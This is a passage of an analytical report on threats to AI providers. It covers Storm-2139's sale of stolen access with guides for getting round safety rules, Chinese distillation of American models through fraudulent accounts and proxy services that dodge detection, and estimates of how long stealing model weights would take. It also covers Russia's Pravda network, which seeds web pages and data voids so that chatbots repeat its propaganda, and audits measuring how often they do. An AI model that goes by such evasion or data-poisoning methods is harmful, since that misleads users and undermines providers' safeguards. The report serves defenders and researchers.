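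In December 2024, Microsoft sued the unidentified members of a network of alleged resellers, which it calls Storm-2139, in a US federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says the network collected customers' keys from public sources and sold access to AI services, including Microsoft's own, along with instructions for getting round their safety rules. Buyers used this access to make forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities.

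Microsoft says some suspected members responded to the lawsuit by writing to its lawyers and blaming one another. The case is civil and rests on Microsoft's own investigation, so the company's claims are not findings of guilt. If they are right, at least some customers were paying mainly to avoid the rules, so a provider could not compete for them by lowering its prices.

### Ransoms for code, models and prompts

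Criminals can also threaten to publish an AI company's secrets. After the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, TeamPCP advertised five gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal code for training, testing and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked for no more than $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer and invited Mistral to be that buyer. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* says the group threatened to publish everything within about a week if nobody paid.

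Mistral confirmed that attackers had got into a code management system and briefly contaminated some of its packages. It said the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data and research systems were safe. The names in TeamPCP's advertisement look like those of real internal projects, but they do not show how valuable the contents are.

The price is low for an AI company's secrets. Training code is of limited use without the data, computing power and staff to run it, and a legitimate rival that bought it would risk a lawsuit. The obvious buyer was therefore Mistral. But paying would not have guaranteed that the code stayed private, since a thief can keep a copy after promising to sell only one copy.

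A finished model, like the one stolen in the healthcare case that Google reported, might be worth more to a thief because anyone with its weights can use it immediately. A specialised model may also reveal something about the private records used to train it, which would give its owner another reason to pay a ransom.

Prompts can be as sensitive as code, because people paste contracts, customer records and unreleased software into them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many such companies, responded by removing 125 connections from its list of those eligible for "zero data retention", a promise that a company will not store customers' prompts. This promise limits what a thief can find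 in old records, but does not stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive.

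## The accusations that China copies AI models and steals AI research

A rival can copy some of an AI model's abilities by training another model on the first model's answers, without breaking into the company that runs it. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale through false accounts. They also accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into networks to steal AI research.

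### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Google researchers first developed the technique in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

In the original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answer. Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph and gives a 70% chance that it shows a wolf, 29% a husky and 1% a cat. The label "wolf" alone would tell the student less, because the probabilities also show that wolves look much more like huskies than like cats. Training adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

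L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i, and qᵢ is the student's. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Someone using a commercial chatbot usually sees only the text it writes, not the probability it gave each possible word. The same formula still works, with p set to 1 for the word the teacher chose and 0 for every other word. But each answer then contains less information about the teacher, so training the student takes more answers.

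A developer who wants a student to get better at programming might take these steps:

1. Write a large number of programming tasks, or ask the teacher to write them.
2. Send the tasks to the teacher and save its solutions, with its reasoning if possible.
3. Remove duplicates and wrong solutions, perhaps with the teacher's help.
4. Train the student to imitate the solutions that remain.
5. Give the student harder tasks, have the teacher grade its attempts, and reward the good ones.

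*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, describes all these uses of a teacher model. In the last step, the student model trains on its own outputs and the teacher only has to evaluate them.

Companies routinely distil their own models because smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. Toner cites Google's Gemini Flash models, which were distilled from larger Gemini models. OpenAI also offers tools that let business customers distil its models into their own versions.

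During distillation, the teacher's weights stay on the company's servers. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a whole model and is only one part of a longer training process. The student's developer still needs a base model, chips and skilled staff. The student learns mainly what the questions cover, so a campaign of programming questions would do little for its medical knowledge.

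Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because a developer can leave refusals out of the training data, but Anthropic does not report testing whether any of the Chinese models lack these safeguards.

### What makes it an offence

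OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese developer that distils Claude therefore breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and if it opened the account under a false name, it also deceived Anthropic.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation is usually not theft under American law. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation does not copy, but it does not protect text that an AI wrote by itself. Patent law does not apply, and the AI companies have not claimed that it does. A trade secret must be something its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's answers.

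Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, offers a better case than trade-secret law. Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act, especially since a Supreme Court decision in 2021. But a company that keeps opening false accounts after the provider has shut it out may be bypassing a real barrier. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) favours much tougher action than Sokhansanj does, but agrees that computer-fraud law may fit better. It adds that American courts would have trouble reaching defendants in China.

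The trade-secret argument depends partly on what the copiers obtained. Many American companies hide a model's full chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering, because it is excellent training material. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of anyone extracting it. Google says it protected Gemini's reasoning from one attempt. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces a new explanation rather than revealing the hidden one. If a company extracted large amounts of hidden reasoning, Sokhansanj's argument would be weaker.

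### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI was the first of the three to complain. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models but declined to give details of its evidence. OpenAI said more in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically and hid the source of their requests by sending them through other companies' routing services. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's accusation in the memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

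Google also reported distillation in February 2026, but did not blame China. It described attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. In its main example, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make the model reveal its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened. In September, Google described a campaign about a thousand times larger, with more than 100 million prompts.

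Anthropic's February accusation was the most detailed. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools by AI agents |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
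| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax was responsible for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The overall average was about 670 exchanges per account, but usage varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

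In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. In a letter to two senators, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, 2026). That is about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a single account's activity would not have looked suspicious by volume. To detect the campaign, Anthropic would have had to notice that thousands of accounts were working together.

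### The joint US advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The State Department then instructed American diplomats by cable to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar (2026).

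On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further and accused six companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It lists the models that each company used, with some details from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) in the last row:

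| Company | Period | Some of the American models | What they helped to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Programming and customer-service skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
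| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also use "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide which country they came from. When a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. Criminals who resell stolen AI access use similar programs to pool accounts, so a provider may struggle to tell whether the users are customers of those criminals or engineers at a rival company.

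CNAS explains that no one company can see a whole campaign because a distiller can reach the same American model through its developer, a cloud company or a routing service. Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it will not share their questions and answers with the models' developers, which protects honest customers' secrets but also hides distillers from the developers.

The agencies advise providers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, for example by making the reasoning shallower or the style inconsistent. This resembles data poisoning by the defender, since it aims to make a rival's training data less useful. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large businesses can produce some of the same warning signs as distillers. A provider that guessed wrong would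 be secretly giving a paying customer worse answers.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic attributes the February campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence". It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The identities and timing together make a reasonably strong case, although someone using Claude for everyday work might also switch to a new model.

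Anthropic describes the network addresses, payment methods and account records it relied on but does not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot check Anthropic's case as several companies did with the Mastra packages.

The figure of 16 million may also include some ordinary use. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, which would break Anthropic's rules but is not distillation. Anthropic does not explain how it separated these kinds of traffic.

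The Chinese newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence". Readers do have to take the agencies' lists of models and dates on trust, and some of the details are inconsistent. The advisory says DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain some of them, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. The agencies may have combined several campaigns under one date range, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the finer details.

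The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so those who quoted it as the model's full cost did the most to mislead the public.

Some of the best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and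 GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

Such papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models. But the researchers published their methods openly, and the examples are small compared with Anthropic's figures. The papers are not evidence of false accounts or of campaigns with millions of requests.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the Chinese companies they accuse, which gives them a commercial reason to stress how much those companies copied. Anthropic also has a political reason, because it supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It says that distillation strengthens the case for these restrictions because it shows that apparent Chinese breakthroughs depend partly on American models.

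### What the companies and China reply

The six companies did not respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has denied part of the accusation, telling Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of design changes, not distillation. Both design changes and distillation could have contributed, but Moonshot's denial contradicts the agencies, who say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

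China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory baseless. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the ministry's full reply. The ministry says distillation is a neutral technique, that American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and that American security agencies are protecting a few companies' profits. It also complains that some American companies' terms unfairly exclude whole countries. The reply does not address the false accounts. A US official told Reuters that, in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

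The accusation of double standards has some merit. Elon Musk acknowledged at a trial in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The American companies also trained their models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

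The ministry's own comparison is weaker, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone, including American companies, to distil it. The pirated books are a better comparison, since their authors had not agreed to Anthropic's use either. Just Security answers that authors can sue American companies in American courts, while Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of false accounts and may pass the results to China's military. This is a reason for the US government to act, but it does not rebut the charge that the AI companies object to being treated as they have treated others.

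### How much has copying helped?

The US agencies say distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work on AI. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thinks it must help somewhat, but she doubts that it is the main reason they stay close behind. She considers Chinese AI scientists innovative. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

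CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. These are good reasons to think the companies benefit, but they do not show by how much.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, that the 16 million exchanges with Claude amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for one stage of R1's training, in which the model learned to imitate good answers. A third of the Claude material would be 8 to 21 times as much, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" difference that CNAS claims.

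More importantly, the three companies took unequal shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they totaled 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's estimate for that one stage. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, so this does not clear it of copying, but its known use of Claude is too small to explain its success. Sokhansanj similarly notes that DeepSeek made by far the fewest exchanges despite having some of China's most powerful models.

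The same calculation for MiniMax gives between 122 and 325 billion tokens, enough to matter a good deal if most were useful for training.

Distillation can also be cheap. At the Claude Opus 4.6 prices used in the LLMjacking example, all 16 million exchanges would have cost between $750,000 and $10 million, depending on their length and how much of the text Claude wrote. Shared subscriptions would have reduced the cost further. Training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Toner. C in the payoff formula is therefore small. L has also been small so far, because the US government has named the companies but had not added any of them to its trade blacklist over distillation by mid-October 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

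Measuring precisely how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS says nobody outside the companies has the model or the data, and a full-scale test could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and less well at abstract puzzles. This could mean that their developers copied programming skills, which are easier to extract, or that they concentrated on skills customers pay for.

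Blocking distillation might show how much Chinese companies depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported disrupting distillation campaigns in autumn 2026, and Lin reports that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, has fallen behind schedule. But in November the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and a source Lin quotes blames the delay on those restrictions. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects that losing distilled data would slow minor updates first, while losing chips would do more harm to entirely new models.

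A company that depends on copying also has to wait for somebody else to make the next advance, as the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned. Distillation therefore seems better suited to helping Chinese companies stay close to American ones than overtake them.

### Did the Chinese government direct it?

None of the accusers has published evidence that the Chinese government ordered the distillation. The agencies say only that it probably happened with the government's "awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government paid for it or directed it. They do not say who in the government knew.

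Official Chinese documents encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, for example, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distilling models for industrial use. But according to the Reuters review, the documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have also recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers, which suggests that the ministry is not running the campaigns.

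CNAS notes that the three companies accused in February used similar methods and suggests they may have coordinated. But they could all have hired the same proxy services, or learned the methods from engineers who changed jobs.

The Chinese state can benefit from a company's model whatever the company's reasons for copying an American one. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. On the published evidence, the companies are commercial rivals whose work also serves their government's aim of catching up with the United States, so they are state-aligned at most, not state-sponsored.

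### Hackers who look for AI research

The case for state involvement is stronger in ordinary espionage. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Google describes a group called UNC6508 as a Chinese state actor. The group spies on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America and specifically looks for their AI research.

None of these targets makes a popular chatbot. Google said in February that it had not seen any state hacking group it tracks attack a leading model directly in 2025. A university or hospital is probably easier to break into than a large AI company, and it may have research that no chatbot could supply, such as ways of applying AI to medical records or military equipment. Distillation cannot reveal unpublished experiments because it only copies what a public model does.

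The magazine does not report how many institutions the group entered or what it took. Google calls the group Chinese, but the "UNC" label means the investigation is at an early stage. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence from the summary.

eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies. It names five Chinese groups that attacked technology companies more than any other kind. One of them, Murky Panda, tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, mostly in the United States.

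These figures cover technology companies in general, most of which do not develop AI models. CrowdStrike infers that AI capabilities are "likely" to be valuable targets from China's aims, not from a count of stolen AI research. The hackers may have wanted other secrets or access to the companies' customers. The percentage covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike attributed to a state, so it excludes those by criminals.

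### Weights and insiders

The weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take from an AI company, because whoever has them can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards. Toner says the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal. Copying three terabytes would take less than seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief who slowed the transfer to 10 megabits per second to avoid notice would need about four weeks.

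Toner's examples of successful thefts from AI companies all involve something other than a leading model's weights:

| What the thief wanted or took | Case |
|---|---|
| Training methods | In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about its technology |
| Training data | In 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor |
| Chip secrets | In 2022 and 2023 an engineer took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips |

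Criminals have stolen at least one specialised model, in the healthcare case that Google reported, but Toner gives no example of a state stealing a leading model's weights. Such a theft might have gone unnoticed, or the company might have chosen not to announce it. Training methods are easier to take than weights. Toner says that a valuable idea may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such ideas in their heads when they change companies.

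The engineer who took Google's files was Linwei Ding, a Chinese national. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 and, according to Axios, accused him of sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. His conviction is better evidence than any of the accusations about distillation, because a court tested the case and Ding could answer it. But it does not show that the Chinese government directed him, because the Act covers both theft meant to benefit a foreign government and ordinary theft of trade secrets, and neither requires proof that a government ordered the theft.

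A later case at OpenAI is unresolved. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that an engineer there had been arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The accusation alone doesn't link the engineer to any state, since an executive's conversations could interest a competitor, an investor or a journalist as much as a foreign intelligence service.

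## Russia's Pravda network and government efforts to shape chatbot answers

A government can try to change what a chatbot tells people without breaking into it. Chatbots learn from public web pages and search the web for answers, so they may repeat a version of events that the government publishes there. Researchers suspect a pro-Russian operation called the Pravda network of doing this with millions of articles a year.

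### News with hardly any readers

The Pravda network (Russian for "truth") is a group of websites that automatically copy, translate and republish pro-Russian news. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), a case study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), lists the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the broadcaster RT and Telegram channels among its main sources. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of the earliest sites display Tigerweb's logo, which further supports the attribution (DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025)).

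The EU imposed sanctions on Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, cites exiled Russian researchers who say that Shevchenko started out in web development and search optimisation and worked briefly for a state IT company. That former job is weak evidence that the government directs the network, so the public evidence supports calling it state-aligned rather than state-sponsored.

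DFRLab counts more than 150 websites in the Pravda network, in over 80 languages. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts 87 sites, and *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Newport and Jankowicz, 2025) counts 182 domains and subdomains. The totals probably differ because one web address can host many language editions. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

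Very few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Newport and Jankowicz also found the sites awkward for people to use. Their organisation, the American Sunlight Project, therefore suspected that the sites were meant for machines to read, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

Output may have fallen since then, at least in German. According to Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of over 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

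### Training data and live search

Material on the web can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may collect it as training data, and it can then influence the model's answers for as long as people use that model. The chatbot may also find it while searching the web to answer a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval works within hours of publication, but a provider can stop it by blocking the site.

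Some evidence suggests that Pravda articles could reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, an archive used to train AI models, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release has roughly two billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000 articles, they would be about one page in 50,000. Developers also filter the archive before using it.

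The researchers could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. They needed a large model that continues a text and has not had a chatbot's later training. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, but its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they tested it on older propaganda instead. Given the first sentence of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

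The same test failed with Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't ensure that a model can recite it. A model can also complete an article containing a false claim after seeing its opening, yet reject the claim when asked whether it is true. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" therefore fairly describes what the archive holds, but is weak evidence about chatbots' answers.

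There is better evidence that chatbots pick up the network's claims through live search than through training. Chatbots have repeated claims about events after their training ended, which they can only have found by searching, and they often cite the pages they used. The Decoder also reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then started using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, which suggests that it was finding the claims through search rather than repeating them from training.

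Other websites help Pravda articles turn up in searches by linking to them, because search engines tend to treat a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page disputes the article. ISD found 919 sites that had linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. About 81% of these pages treated the Pravda article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russian-aligned operation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. These links matter because chatbots search Wikipedia and developers train models on it.

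### Why the first audits disagreed

The figure that made the network famous comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and offers its services to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* describes the three prompts they used for each claim: an innocent prompt that asked whether the claim was true, a leading prompt that assumed it was, and a malign prompt that asked for help spreading it. This makes 450 responses in all.

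The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of responses, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. About 151 responses repeated a claim, but only 56 of all responses linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 repeated a claim without a Pravda link. The chatbots may have drawn on the network without citing it, but many of the claims were also available elsewhere. For example, the claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump came from a staged video made by a different Russian operation, Storm-1516. The audit therefore shows that chatbots repeated claims Pravda had published, but it doesn't establish that Pravda caused them to.

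*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its method of classifying answers. It also accused NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. In their own test, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network.

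Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows how much depended on the question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Responses | Responses with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found in Pravda stories, such as American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

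Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. When a chatbot searches for a claim that no reputable outlet has covered, it finds mostly the sites that invented or repeated it. The researchers think data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because they would expect grooming to produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions.

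That argument works reasonably well against the idea that Pravda has changed what models learn in training, but less well for live search. An operation that wants chatbots to find its articles will do best where few other sources cover the topic, and it can create its own data void by inventing an event that nobody else will have reported. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes a similar point about false stories that spread through fringe sites. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create data voids deliberately. A data void explains why such an attack works, so finding one does not show that no attack took place.

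Their sample is also smaller than it looks. All 34 Pravda links came in answers to five questions, and 28 of the links came from Copilot, often in the same way every time. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 responses that supported false claims, but it never linked to Pravda. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. This again suggests that the network is only one of several causes of chatbots' errors about Russia.

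*Talking points*, an ISD study (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and counted how often the answers cited any source attributed to the Russian state, whether or not they endorsed it. About 18% of the answers cited one, but only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

The wording of the question mattered here too. Neutral questions produced Russian state sources 11% of the time, questions with a pro-Russian slant 18%, and demands for evidence of a pro-Russian claim 24%. ISD asked equal numbers of each kind, so its overall figure is a simple average of the three rates. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what mix real users ask, but if nine in ten of their questions were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, the same rates would average 12%.

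NewsGuard defends its loaded prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that people often want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe. This is a good reason to include leading questions, but it does not apply to the malign prompts, which ask for help in spreading a false claim. A person who makes such a request is using AI as a tool and is not being deceived by it, so an average that includes these prompts overstates how often a chatbot misleads someone who wants to know the truth.

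### Tests in 2026

NewsGuard reported improvement within months of its first audit. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found in May 2025 that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. The March figure was about 52% on the same measure, though the two audits may have used different claims.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false news in general doubled in the year to August 2025, after their makers let them search the web and made them refuse fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026.

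Chatbots were fairly resistant to foreign propaganda in the broadest recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six popular chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims.

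Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR did count partly correct answers as failures. In one case, Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not confirm the story. Google also said that some answers had since changed, and the questions Bing had failed no longer produced an AI summary. Repeating the same test would therefore make the products look better than they are.

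Demos, a British think tank, tested how five AI models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), an EU-sanctioned group created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The researchers drew 50 narratives from ten R-FBI articles, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Miller (2026), the study's lead author, writes in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of the 3,000 responses served R-FBI's purpose and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning about the source. The other 52% refuted the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

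The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index, a research group that tested only data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated Russian claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But the study counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot named its source and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

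One question was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers ranged from rejecting the claim to stating it as fact.

| Test | What it asked about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, with innocent, leading and malign prompts | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
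| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of broad and narrow false claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine, in neutral and loaded questions | Cited a Russian state source | 18% |
| NPR, July 2026 | False claims from three countries, in neutral and leading questions | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
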